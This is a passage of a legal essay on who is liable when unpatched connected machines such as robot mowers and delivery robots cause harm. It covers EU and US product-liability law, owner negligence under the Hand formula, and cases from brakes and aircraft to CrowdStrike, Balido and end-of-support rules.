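A maker can improve its position by installing patches automatically, recording who switches this off and warning those owners repeatedly, because this gives it good evidence that installation was beyond its control. A maker that posts a file on its website without telling anyone has little such evidence. A court could well decide that an unannounced download was not "supplied", the word the recital uses in its example of an owner who does not install a safety update.

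### Which products and countries the directive reaches

Which law applies depends on when the product first reached the EU market. The 1985 directive still governs products that reached it before 9 December 2026, including most of the connected machines now in use. Under that directive, the maker of an older robot can still argue that a defect arose after the sale, even if the defect is a missing update.

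A large software update can bring an older machine under the new directive. Under recital 40, a product that its maker substantially modifies through an update counts as reaching the market at the time of the modification. For example, if a mower sold in 2025 receives an update in 2028 that lets it cross public pavements on its own, the update probably creates a hazard not foreseen in the original risk assessment, so the new directive would apply. A security patch would not normally have this effect, because it lowers the risk without changing the product's purpose.

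EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will miss the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known public progress (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain). Germany has since finished. The Bundestag passed its law on 8 October, the government published it on 27 October, and it applies from 9 December. Austria had a ministry draft but, as Januschewsky noted on 4 December, still no government bill before parliament. Northern Ireland has the same deadline, according to *Transposition Time Updates* by the law firm CMS.

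If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, victims there have to sue under the existing law, because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret the existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite it. A claimant who loses money because of the delay may have a claim against the state, but this is a slow way to get compensation for an injury.

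National laws will also differ a little where the directive allows it. Reed Smith report that Finland will still not allow the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A robot's maker could therefore be liable for an undiscoverable defect in Finland but not in Germany.

A business whose losses fall outside the directive has to rely on its contract or on fault-based claims under national law. Such claims could reach a maker that carelessly failed to act on a known flaw. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) described it as unsettled whether claimants in Germany can still use fault-based tort law alongside the new product liability rules. The directive preserves national claims that rest on grounds other than a defect, which suggests that a claim for careless monitoring after sale should survive, but a German court may have to confirm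 it.

### The United States

American law has no general federal equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act, so a claimant usually has to find the maker's duty in state law. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute that many state courts consult, accepts a duty to warn after sale if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. Four things matter:

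1. The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
2. It can identify the people who need the warning, and they are probably unaware of the risk.
3. It can reach them effectively, and they can act on what it tells them.
4. The risk is serious enough to justify the cost of warning.

Connected products meet the middle two conditions more easily than most products. A carmaker in 1970 had to hunt for people who had bought its cars second-hand, while the maker of a connected robot can put a message on the robot's screen. But a duty to warn doesn't require the maker to repair the product. The maker might satisfy it by telling owners to disconnect the robot from the internet, even if it never writes a patch.

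The Restatement sets a much stricter test for liability over recalls. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order requires the recall, or if the seller starts one voluntarily and carries it out carelessly. A security update resembles a recall more than a warning because it replaces a faulty part of the product. If courts follow that analogy, a maker that releases no patch may face less liability than one that releases a bad patch, which is a poor incentive. American claimants therefore have good reason to argue that the product was already defective when they bought it, because that argument does not depend on any duty to update.

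Software licences create another obstacle. Sellers can often disclaim implied warranties by supplying software "as is", and they can limit what they pay for lost profits and other knock-on losses. These terms work best against businesses with purely financial losses. American commercial law presumes that a clause limiting compensation for personal injury from consumer goods is unfair, and a bystander has not agreed to any licence. In the EU, Article 15 of the directive prevents a maker from using a contract to limit its liability to the injured person.

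Makers can also face claims under consumer-protection law, mainly when they misdescribe their security. In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, settled a case against the router maker ASUS. The commission alleged, among other things, that the company's update tool reported owners' software as up to date when a newer, safer version existed. ASUS had to set up a security programme with independent audits for 20 years. The commission also sued D-Link, which settled in 2019. TP-Link, another maker of home routers, faced consumer-protection suits in 2026.

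ASUS owners who trusted the tool had no reason to look for a patch, so the case also shows that an uninstalled update is not always the owner's fault. But this kind of law has a weakness as a source of duties, because it is easier to use against a maker that promises regular updates and then stops than against one that never promised any.

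## Deciding what the owner had to do

The European Union's product liability rules do not cover careless owners, so a person hurt by an unpatched machine usually has to sue its owner in negligence. The court must then decide whether a reasonable person in the owner's position would have installed the update before the attack. An injured owner who sues the maker faces much the same inquiry, because the owner's own carelessness reduces the award. Some car statutes name the owner directly and hospitals have duties of their own, but for most other machines a court has only this general standard. It becomes easier to apply as four questions:

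1. Did the owner know about the update, or should they have known?
2. Could they install it?
3. How long did they have?
4. Did installing it carry risks of its own?

An owner who could not have known of an update, or had no means of installing it, was not careless in missing it. That owner may still have been careless in another way, such as by leaving a robot running after learning that strangers could control it. The time an owner took to install an update and the risk of installing it are both matters of degree, and a riskier update justifies a longer delay for testing.

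### A householder and a fleet operator

Suppose a householder owns one robot mower, a delivery company runs 200 robots, and both receive a security update on the same day.

The householder should read messages on the mower's screen or in its app, but nobody expects a householder to follow security bulletins. The wording of the message also matters. *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (Massacci and Di Tizio, 2023) describes a WhatsApp update that closed a critical flaw which the spyware company NSO Group had exploited. The note to users mentioned only that they could now see stickers in full size. Someone who postpones an update described like that has no reason to think anyone's safety depends on it.

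The delivery company has less excuse, because it can subscribe to the maker's security notices, keep a list of its robots and their software versions, and make one employee responsible for checking the notices against the list. If it does none of this, it cannot rely on its ignorance, because it should have known what those steps would have revealed.

Either owner may be unable to install the update. The mower may be out of range of the home Wi-Fi, or its online account may still belong to the person who sold it. The company may depend on a contractor, or its warranty may forbid installing the update early. A careful company in that position presses whoever can install the update to do so, keeps a record of its requests, and considers whether the robots should stay on the street in the meantime.

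Time should run from when the owner had a real chance to act. If the notice arrives on the day a family leaves for a fortnight's holiday, time should run from their return. The company has staff on duty every day, but it has more to test, because a failed update disables the householder's only mower but could leave 200 delivery robots stranded on public pavements. However, the company can try the update on five robots first, which the owner of a single mower cannot do. Its size therefore justifies a short delay but makes a long one harder to excuse.

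### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard, the American judge Learned Hand wrote this kind of weighing as a formula. Let *B* be the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is negligent when

*B* < *P* × *L*

For an update, *P* should be how much installing it lowers the probability of harm, since an attacker may have another way in.

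Installing the mower's update takes 15 minutes of the householder's attention, worth €5, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the mower, which would cost €1,000 to replace. The burden is therefore €5 + €1 = €6. Over the next year, the update lowers the chance of a hijacking that injures someone by 1 in 10,000, and such an injury would cost €100,000. The expected harm avoided is €10, which is more than the burden, so the householder ought to install the update.

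On the same figures, waiting one week adds only about €0.20 of expected harm (€10 divided by 52), so a householder can leave the job until Saturday without being careless, but not keep postponing it all year. If attackers start using the flaw widely and the 1 in 10,000 risk arises every week instead of every year, each week of delay adds €10 of expected harm, which is more than the whole job costs.

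The delivery company's choice is harder. Updating its 200 robots today would take them all out of service for a day and cost €30,000, since each earns €150 a day. The company has not yet tested the update, and there is a 2 per cent chance that it disables the fleet for five days, which adds an expected €3,000. Waiting for a planned shutdown in three weeks would avoid both costs, but each week until then there is a 0.5 per cent chance that an attacker takes over the fleet through the flaw. A takeover would cause €4 million in harm because the flaw exposes every robot at once. The company could also switch off the robots' remote-control feature today for €2,000, which would remove four fifths of the risk.

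| Choice | Cost to the company | Expected harm over three weeks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the shutdown | €0 | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| Update today | €33,000 | €0 | €33,000 |
| Switch off remote control today, update at the shutdown | €2,000 | €12,000 | €14,000 |

Once the company has switched off remote control, it may leave the update until the shutdown, because updating today would cost €33,000 to avoid €12,000 of expected harm. If this cheap interim measure were not available, the company would have to take its fleet off the street to update today. It would be negligent if it neither switched off remote control nor updated today. Even if the risk of attack were a tenth as large, switching off remote control would avoid €4,800 of expected harm for €2,000.

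Real owners do not know *P* this precisely, and courts rarely calculate the formula. It is more useful for showing which facts matter, such as whether attackers were already using the flaw, whether a partial measure was available and how many people one intrusion could hurt. Any standard short of perfect safety accepts some risk to strangers, which weakens the common moral objection that the formula lets a company weigh its own savings against a stranger's injury. A court that thinks the formula undervalues a lost leg can also raise *L*.

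### Brakes

Courts have long decided what the owner of a dangerous machine must do to maintain it, and cases about failed car brakes are the closest precedent for unpatched autonomous systems. In California, Ramona Rath's brakes failed and she hit Kathleen Maloney's car, which was waiting at a traffic light. A garage had overhauled the brakes three months earlier, and a hose it had fitted badly burst after rubbing against a wheel. Rath had no warning, and only a mechanic could have found the fault. In *Maloney v. Rath*, the state's chief justice, Traynor (1968), accepted that she had not been careless herself but held her liable because her duty to take reasonable care of her brakes was "nondelegable", meaning that she answered for the garage's carelessness as if it were her own.

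The Supreme Court of California refused to make drivers strictly liable. Rath would have owed nothing if she could prove that the hose had burst even though everyone had done careful work. In a companion case, *Clark v. Dziabas*, the court required an owner to show that the brake failure was not due to the carelessness of anyone working for them. There was no evidence of who had soldered the brake line or when, and under this rule such missing evidence counts against the owner. In a later case against a trucking company, the court repeated that a defendant cannot avoid liability just by showing that it left inspection and repair to others.

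Suppose the delivery company pays a contractor to patch its robots, and the contractor misses one. Under the California approach, the company would compensate the injured pedestrian and then try to recover the money from the contractor. Traynor's reasons largely fit this case. The owner benefits from the machine, chooses the contractor, can insist on a solvent one or demand an indemnity, and can buy insurance. The reasons fit much less well when only the maker can write or install the patch, because the owner cannot hire anyone else to do it. The ruling also relied on California statutes about brakes, which the court read as recognising that badly maintained vehicles threaten death or serious injury. Even without a statute, a court might consider a 500-kilogram delivery robot similarly dangerous, but probably not a robot vacuum cleaner.

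English law reached a similar practical result through its rules on proof. In *Henderson v Henry E Jenkins and Sons*, a lorry's brakes failed on a hill and the lorry killed a man, whose widow sued the owners. A brake pipe had corroded. According to the headnote in Lloyd's Law Reports' *Henderson v. Henry E. Jenkins & Sons and Evans* (1969), the corrosion was not visible with the pipe in place, and there was evidence of regular maintenance. Lord Pearson explained that the claimant always has to prove negligence, but if the proven facts suggest carelessness, the claimant wins unless the defendant offers an adequate answer. The House of Lords decided for the widow by a majority. The owners had shown that they followed an ordinary maintenance routine, but not that the lorry had been used in an ordinary way, and an unusual cargo could have corroded the pipe faster and made a closer inspection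 necessary.

The same approach would help a pedestrian who proves that a delivery robot was running software seven months out of date. A court could infer carelessness from that, and the company would then have to produce its test results, rollout plan or correspondence with the maker. A company that keeps no such records may lose even if it had a good reason for the delay.

### Aircraft

Aviation law leaves owners less to decide. Under eCFR's *§ 91.403 General*, a US federal rule, the "owner or operator of an aircraft is primarily responsible" for keeping it airworthy. This includes complying with airworthiness directives, which are the regulator's orders to correct a fault. A parallel rule for commuter and charter airlines, eCFR's *§ 135.413 Responsibility for airworthiness*, makes the certified operator primarily responsible for its aircraft, engines and parts.

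In November 2025 regulators applied this power to software. Airbus had investigated an incident on a JetBlue flight on 30 October and found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls needed. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the US regulator ordered operators of the affected A320-family aircraft to change the software before the next flight. The emergency measures covered about 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). Operators could fix newer aircraft between flights in a few hours at most, but some older ones needed new hardware.

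No attacker was involved, but the episode shows how a strict owner's duty works in practice. The regulator had already weighed the danger against the cost of delay for the whole fleet, so an airline that flew without the fix could not have defended itself by citing cancelled flights. The airlines could comply because they had maintenance staff, aircraft records and a regulator to tell them what to do. The owner of a robot mower has none of these, and the delivery company has at most the staff and the records.

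### Home Wi-Fi

German courts have been much more lenient toward owners in a line of cases. While a man was on holiday, someone used his home Wi-Fi to share a song, and the company that marketed the rights sued the Wi-Fi's owner. In May 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that he owed no damages, because nobody had shown that he shared the song or deliberately helped. Schweda (2010) reports in *BGH Finds WLAN Operator Liable* that the court still granted an order against him for failing to secure the network. Private owners had to take the security measures that were usual for households when they bought the router, but they did not have to keep their networks at the latest technical standard. The man's encryption was adequate for 2006, but he had kept the manufacturer's password.

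In *Dead Island* (2018), the BGH summed up the household duty as using the encryption standard current at the time of purchase and an individual password that is long and secure enough. The court had held in November 2016 that an owner who meets the market standard is not liable for what strangers do on the network, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2017). The router in that case used a code set at the factory, but nothing showed that other routers shared it. The weakness in that type of router became public only in 2014, after the infringement.

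These rulings should not be read so broadly that the duty ends at purchase, which would excuse almost any householder who ignores updates. The court was unwilling to make private people follow technical progress and perhaps buy new equipment, but it did require them to set a password. Pressing a button to install a free patch when notified is much closer to setting a password than to buying new equipment. Sharing a song also does far less harm than driving a mower into a child. The claim was for an order to stop, whereas a negligence claim would be for compensation. German law has since replaced this kind of liability with a right to demand that access be blocked.

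The 2018 judgment was also more lenient with businesses than with private owners. A café or hotel offering Wi-Fi had to secure the network only after being notified of an infringement, because an earlier duty could have made the service too burdensome to offer. There is little reason to give a delivery company the same allowance, since its robots can injure people before anyone has cause to complain.

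### Wyndham and Equifax

American regulators have pursued businesses that left their own systems unpatched, and the reasoning resembles the Hand formula. Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009 and took the card details of more than 619,000 customers. The Federal Trade Commission alleged, among other failings, that Wyndham let a hotel connect a server whose operating system had received no security update for over three years.

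In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), a federal appeals court rejected Wyndham's argument that nobody had told it what level of security the law required. The ban on unfair practices requires weighing costs and benefits, including the probability and size of harm to consumers. The court thought Wyndham should have seen the likely result of that weighing, at least after the second break-in. The company settled later that year, paying no fine but accepting 20 years of security obligations. An owner therefore cannot count on the lack of a written patching deadline as a defence.

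The credit bureau Equifax knew about the update and could have installed it. In March 2017 it was warned of a critical flaw in Apache Struts, a widely used web software package, and a patch was available. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the security team ordered staff to patch vulnerable systems within 48 hours, but nobody checked that they had. Attackers got in that May and took data on about 147 million people. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal and state authorities.

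*Quantifying Users' Beliefs about Software Updates* (2018) attributes the breach to a system administrator's failure to apply the update. The commission's account puts more weight on the missing check, which is the fairer criticism of a large organisation because someone will always overlook a patch. A company that sets itself a 48-hour deadline has also conceded that it considered the job urgent. A regulator brought both cases, and both concerned stolen data, so neither decides what a careless owner owes an injured pedestrian, but they show what American authorities expect of a business with a security team.

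### Why people do not update

It is less clear what to expect of householders, many of whom dislike updates for understandable reasons. The 2018 survey asked 200 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace, how often each of 15 complaints about updates was true. Statistical analysis sorted most of the complaints into three groups. Of the participants, 40.5 per cent objected to the time, restarts and disk space that updates require. Another 29.2 per cent doubted that updates were necessary, typically because everything already worked. Only 7.5 per cent worried about lost data or malicious software. A second sample, of about 200 people for each question, gave similar answers on 11 of the 15 complaints and was somewhat more worried about the other four, which included lost data and malware. The survey asked about updates in general, so the percentages may not apply to machines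 that can hurt someone.

Better information seems to encourage users to update. In *Security implications of user non-compliance behavior to software updates* (2024), Tamanna, Anwar and Stephens showed Windows users a risk score for not updating and details of the vulnerabilities. The users' stated willingness to update rose significantly, though people who say they would update may not do it.

*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin et al., 2019) studied 220 customers of an internet provider whose home devices had caught Mirai, malware that takes over products such as cameras and uses them to attack others. The provider quarantined some customers, restricting their internet access until they dealt with the problem. It emailed others and told a control group nothing. In the quarantined group, 92 per cent of the infections were gone within 14 days. The emails had no observable effect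 compared with sending no notice. Many infections disappeared even without a notice, probably in part because restarting a device clears Mirai from its memory, though it doesn't fix the original weakness.

The way a maker delivers a warning affects whether an owner should have known about the danger. One email is weak evidence that the owner understood it, while a mower that will not start until someone reads a warning would provide much stronger evidence. The quarantine result suggests that most householders can act on a notice they cannot overlook. Some customers tried to clean an infected camera by running antivirus software on their computers, so they were willing to act but needed clearer instructions.

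Widespread neglect does not by itself excuse an owner. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied them at the time. Hand reasoned that a whole trade may lag behind what prudence requires. A fleet operator therefore cannot justify a six-month delay in patching by showing that its competitors are equally slow. Householders have a better argument, because they are held to the standard of an ordinary prudent person, and ordinary people's habits are some evidence of what that person would do.

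### The case for declining an update

Waiting to install an update sometimes turns out to be the right choice. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon software, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights. *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (Associated Press, 2024) reports that Delta put its losses at $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyer said its liability should be under $10 million.

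Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). A claim of computer trespass also survived. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike installed the update without Delta's knowledge or consent, without even minimal testing and without a staged release, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. The judge dismissed the claims of fraud, product liability and deceptive business practices, and the contract may cap what Delta can recover, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. The ruling did not decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent.

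Another example is the A320 emergency order, which addressed a weakness that an earlier software update had introduced, according to the EU's aviation regulator, EASA (2026). The fix essentially reversed that update, so airlines that had not yet installed the earlier update were safer in this respect than those that had.

Both episodes support testing and staged installation much more than refusing updates. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, so a customer able to delay updates for a few hours would have avoided it. Because the file contained information for detecting attacks rather than a patch for a known vulnerability, a brief delay would have been less risky than with most security updates.

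Massacci and Di Tizio make a more ambitious argument for a "right to not update". They collected data on more than 350 campaigns by 86 groups of advanced attackers over about a decade. More than half the campaigns exploited no software flaw at all and relied instead on tricks such as deceptive emails. Among those that did exploit flaws, 77 per cent used at least one that was already public. That looks like a good reason to update, but they then compared three strategies for five widely used programs, including Microsoft Office and Adobe's Acrobat Reader:

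- installing every new version immediately
- installing every new version after a month of testing
- ignoring new versions until someone published a vulnerability, then updating after a month

Only immediate updating clearly lowered the chance of a successful attack, and even that advantage became doubtful if the attacker moved slightly faster in the same month. The two slower strategies gave statistically indistinguishable results, although waiting for a published flaw required far fewer updates. Massacci and Di Tizio conclude that makers shift blame onto "lazy" users by advising them to stay up to date, and that liability for badly built software should return to the makers.

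They consider it rational to rush a security patch for a published flaw, so their evidence does not support ignoring one. The right they defend mainly covers updates that add new features or whose purpose the maker does not disclose. The Cyber Resilience Act's rule that makers should separate security updates from new features, where technically feasible, would answer much of this complaint. Their data are also limited, because most of the reports gave only the month of an attack and the attackers were mainly interested in particular organisations. Criminals who scan the internet for any vulnerable machine may behave differently, and deceptive messages are a less obvious way into a robot mower, which does not receive email.

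The harder problem is that a right to decline updates could leave an injured bystander with no claim against either the owner or the maker. Under the EU directive, a maker may escape liability for a missing update when installation was beyond its control, and a court might also find that the owner was entitled to decline the update. Such a right would therefore have to come with a change to the maker's defence, so that makers pay for the resulting harm, or with an exception for machines that can injure other people.

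### What counts as prompt in 2026

Until recently, official deadlines for urgent patches were about two weeks. A 2019 order gave US federal agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in systems exposed to the internet, and Britain's Cyber Essentials certification scheme set a 14-day deadline for serious ones. But in their review of earlier research, Tamanna and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers needed only about five days to exploit a flaw after it became public, while makers took 23 to 40 days on average to release a patch.

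AI has since cut the hardest part of the attacker's work to hours, as Anthropic's tests showed, while some fixes still take weeks to reach users. A court could respond by shortening the owner's deadline from two weeks to a day or less, but this would be unrealistic for householders, who sleep, travel and share devices with relatives who dismiss notices. A better standard is to require householders to leave automatic installation on, which takes almost no effort and works at any hour. Carelessness would then usually mean switching it off or refusing the restart that an update needs, and the maker's records can often prove either. A householder whose mower has no automatic updates should get more time, because the maker chose a design that depends on human attention.

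Fleet operators should have to decide quickly how to respond to an urgent notice, even if installing the patch takes longer. Within a day of the notice, the delivery company can find out which robots have the flaw, whether attackers are using it and whether the affected feature can be switched off. It can then try the patch on a few robots and install it on the rest over the following days. If attackers are already taking over similar robots and no partial measure works, the company should stop using the affected robots until they are patched. The same applies when AI or anyone else has found a flaw that the maker has not fixed, because isolation is then the only precaution available.

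Owners may deserve more time to patch if AI finds flaws in large numbers, because they will receive many more patches and each may break something. A company that must test 40 updates a month cannot test each one as carefully as it did when there were two. This supports ranking patches by the danger of the flaws they fix. A company could then defend leaving a minor flaw open for a month if it could show, from its ranking or records, that it had spent the time on a serious one.

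Faster attacks also change who is to blame. An attack six hours after a patch's release will succeed against nearly every careful owner, so an owner's failure to install the patch in that time is not a legal cause of the harm. If the attack comes three months after release, the owner has had ample time to act and should have known that attackers could exploit the flaw within hours of its publication.

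## Handling lapsed subscriptions, ended support and makers that have closed

Some owners cannot simply install an update, because the maker charges for it, has stopped writing fixes for that model, or no longer exists. They may then pay, replace the machine, disconnect it, or keep using it at a known risk. How realistic these options are depends on why the updates stopped.

### Fixes that cost money

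Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025 but still supplies security patches to people who enrol in a programme for them. According to Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)*, home users can pay $30 once, redeem 1,000 points from the company's rewards scheme, or enrol free by syncing their settings with its servers. One licence covers up to ten devices.

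Microsoft has since relaxed these terms. It dropped the syncing condition in the European Economic Area after consumer groups complained that it broke EU law (Holwerda, 2025, *Another win for the Digital Markets Act*). In June 2026 it extended the programme by a year, to October 2027, by editing a support page without an announcement (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year*). Businesses have to use a separate programme, which costs $61 for the first year, $122 for the second and $244 for the third.

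Those prices come from Yona's *It's a Digital David Versus Goliath as Man Sues Microsoft*, which describes a lawsuit by Lawrence Klein, who owns two business laptops. Klein wants Microsoft to keep the updates free until fewer than a tenth of Windows users still run Windows 10, and to state end-of-support dates in its advertising. He also alleges that Microsoft failed to disclose that Windows 10 licences were temporary, according to *Windows 10 User Says Microsoft Stopping Tech Support To Boost Its AI* (Mealey's, 2025). *Microsoft Says Suit Over End Of Windows 10 Tech Support* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that Microsoft asked a federal court in October 2025 to send the dispute to arbitration. Arbitration could settle the dispute between Klein and Microsoft but would not create a precedent.

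A home user who ignored a free patch can hardly argue that support had ended. An owner who would have had to pay for the patch has a stronger defence. In the earlier mower example, a €30 charge would raise the burden of installing the update from €6 to €36. The update would avoid only €10 of expected harm, so a householder who declined it would not be negligent on those figures. They might still be negligent for leaving the mower online if disconnecting it would have been a small burden.

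The same formula gives a different result for the maker. Once it has written a patch for paying customers, sending it to one more mower costs almost nothing, so withholding the patch is hard to justify if the flaw could injure someone. Makers can reply that the fees pay for writing patches, and that without income from old models they would stop supporting them sooner. This is a good argument for charging for support in general, but a much weaker one for withholding an existing patch from a dangerous machine.

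Carmakers have charged for security too. Hyundai's *Security and locking systems*, a page for British customers, offers owners of the Ioniq 5 electric car an "optional" software and hardware upgrade for £49. Thieves in Britain have been taking these cars with a handheld device disguised as a Game Boy, according to midian182's *Hyundai tells Ioniq 5 owners it will fix keyless security flaw*. Hyundai calls the price subsidised and says its cars met all the security standards in force when it made and sold them. On this view the threat changed after the sale, as it would if attackers learned to break encryption that had once been sound. But thieves were already using electronic devices to steal keyless cars when the Ioniq 5 went on sale in 2021, so a court might ask whether Hyundai should have expected this kind of attack.

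In the United States, Hyundai offered many owners free anti-theft software in 2023. Some older cars could not take the software, and owners of some of those models could buy a security kit instead. Charging for new parts is easier to defend than charging for a download, because each extra part costs money to make, but the owner still pays to correct a weakness that the maker designed.

### Balido's hand

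In the California case *Balido v. Improved Machinery, Inc* (1972), the owner of a plastic moulding press had declined to buy a safety fix offered by its maker. Juana Balido was adjusting a part in the press when it closed on her right hand with 175 tons of pressure. She lost three fingers and part of a fourth.

The maker, Improved Machinery, had sold the press in 1953. The press could start while one end of its safety gate was still five inches open, although a state safety order had required better protection since 1949. In 1954 the maker began offering owners a package of extra safety devices. It warned Balido's employer, Olympic Plastics, several times that the press did not meet the state's standard, and in 1963 it quoted $500 for the package (roughly $5,000 in today's money), with free installation. Olympic, which had bought the press second-hand, did not have the devices installed.

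The trial judge dismissed the claim against the maker. He thought that too much time had passed and that Olympic's decision to ignore the warnings was a superseding cause, meaning a later act that relieves the earlier wrongdoer of legal responsibility. The California Court of Appeal reversed the dismissal by two votes to one. It left the maker's liability to a jury, which should decide whether the maker had done everything it reasonably could and whether it should have foreseen that the buyer of a second-hand press would ignore its warnings and refuse to pay.

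The court contrasted this with two cases in which the fix was free. Ford discovered a faulty bonnet catch and told its dealers to fit an extra catch at no charge. One owner refused, a later owner of the car was hurt, and Ford was not liable. A maker of Ferris wheels was also not liable after it sent a customer free parts and offered to install them. A maker can therefore end its liability for a bad design by doing enough to correct it, but under *Balido* an offer to sell the correction may not be enough.

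Justice Compton dissented. He pointed out that the maker could not enter Olympic's factory and change the press, and that nobody had shown that Olympic would have accepted the devices even for free. He also feared that makers would stop warning customers if warnings did not protect them. His last point is serious, but the maker of a connected robot has powers that Improved Machinery lacked. It can often install the patch itself, or switch off the dangerous feature remotely until the owner installs it. A maker that could do either but only sent the owner a bill has a weaker case than Improved Machinery had.

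The ruling is limited partly because Improved Machinery had conceded, for the purposes of the appeal, that its design was deficient. The maker of a robot would probably contest that. The court also confined its reasoning to machinery that endangers life and limb. It distinguished two cases in which a feed producer ignored a chemical company's warning about a danger to cattle, which freed the company from liability. *Balido* would therefore help a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot more than someone who lost money or a car. California courts have continued to follow *Balido* in cases about industrial presses. In *Paverud v. Niagara Machine & Tool Works* (1987), the Court of Appeal cited it and again treated superseding cause as a question of fact.

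Balido could not sue her employer, because California's workers' compensation law limited her to the benefits she had received from it. That left the maker as the only party that might owe her full damages. Warehouse workers injured by an unpatched robot would often be in the same position, and their lawyers would have strong reason to focus on what the maker charged for the patch.

European law is similar. A maker that has finished a patch and is waiting for payment can plainly supply it, so it will struggle to argue under the Product Liability Directive that the missing update was outside its control. It could argue that an owner who refuses to subscribe is like one who refuses to install, but the maker chose to make payment a condition of receiving the patch. The Cyber Resilience Act goes further. Makers of products covered by the Act can charge for security updates only after the support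 period ends, unless they agree otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product.

### The stolen Volkswagen

A lapsed subscription can also switch off a safety feature already in the machine. On 23 February 2023 a man attacked Taylor Shepherd in her driveway near Libertyville, Illinois, and drove away in her Volkswagen Atlas with her two-year-old son inside. A detective who knew the car had a locator immediately called Car-Net, Volkswagen's connected-car service, according to Lake and McHenry County Scanner's *Volkswagen offers tracking service for free* (2023).

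*Atlas Shrugged* (Harper's, 2024) reports that the representative confirmed that Car-Net could locate the car but refused to locate it because Shepherd's free trial had expired. Renewing cost $150. ABC7 Chicago reported in *Volkswagen announces Car-Net changes after Libertyville car theft with child inside* that when the detective explained the emergency, the representative answered that this was company policy. Volkswagen afterwards called the refusal a serious breach of its process for police requests, and later offered the tracking service for free.

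By the time Shepherd's father paid by credit card, someone had found the boy near a car park in Waukegan, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois family couldn't get GPS data for carjacked vehicle with son inside*. The family sued Volkswagen. Almost two years after the attack, the suit was still going and the sheriff's office had identified and charged suspects, CBS News reported in *Woman suing Volkswagen for not tracking car with her 2-year-old inside*.

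The case is useful because the maker could have restored the feature within minutes and knew why it was needed, although no hacker or missing patch was involved. Causation limits the claim. The attacker had already injured Shepherd when the detective called, so the refusal cannot have caused those injuries. The family has to rely on harm the delay added, such as the extra time they spent not knowing whether the boy was alive.

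The case also bears on how much blame an owner deserves for letting a subscription lapse. Someone who declines a tracking service may be thinking about finding the car in a large car park, not about a kidnapping. A robot owner who doesn't renew after a notice about "premium features" has not knowingly given up security patches. To blame the owner, a maker should have to show that it explained what would stop working and what danger would follow.

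### When support has ended

Once a maker stops patching a model, the owner can no longer buy protection from the maker and has to replace the machine, disconnect it or accept the risk. The owner needs to know the end date in time to choose. In November 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a survey of 184 connected products, including hearing aids, security cameras and door locks. For 163 of them, or nearly 89 per cent, the maker's product page did not state how long software support would last. The staff warned that omitting this could break federal warranty law, and could be deceptive if the maker also implied that the product would remain usable for a certain time.

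In 2025 Consumer Reports and other American campaign groups published a model law that would require makers to state a minimum support period and to notify owners when it is about to end. It would also require internet providers to replace outdated routers they had supplied to customers. Legislators in Massachusetts introduced similar bills in early 2026.

There is some evidence that buyers would use this information. *Security Update Labels* (Morgner, Mai and colleagues, 2019) proposed a label showing the date until which the maker guarantees security updates and the longest it will take to patch a reported flaw. A maker that guarantees nothing would have to print that on the label. The researchers tested the idea on more than 1,400 people using conjoint analysis, a market research method. Participants repeatedly chose between invented products that differed in several features, and the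 researchers used those choices to estimate how much each feature mattered.

For a product type that people considered a high security risk, the guaranteed date accounted for 31 per cent of the choice, at least twice as much as any other feature. For a low-risk type it accounted for 20 per cent, still more than any other feature. Participants also preferred a maker that promised patches within 10 days to one that promised them within 30.

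The figures come from choices between imaginary products, so they probably overstate what people would do in a shop, where advertising and habit also influence choices. A label also does nothing for a bystander, and may never reach someone who buys the machine second-hand. Morgner and colleagues therefore want the label on the device as well as the packaging. They also want buyers to have a right to compensation when a promised patch is late or does not work.

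A known end-of-support date makes it harder for an owner to plead ignorance, but the owner still has to decide what to do next. In February 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made that decision for federal civilian agencies by ordering them to remove unsupported "edge" devices, such as routers and firewalls, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet. Agencies had three months to list the affected devices they owned and have 18 months in all to remove them.

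The order does not bind private companies, but a claimant could cite it as evidence of what a careful organisation does. *Balido* offers some support for this, because the court accepted a state safety order as evidence against the maker of a press even though the order was addressed to users of presses. But a company should not treat 18 months as a safe period, since the agency was dealing with thousands of devices across a whole government and a small firm may have only one firewall to replace.

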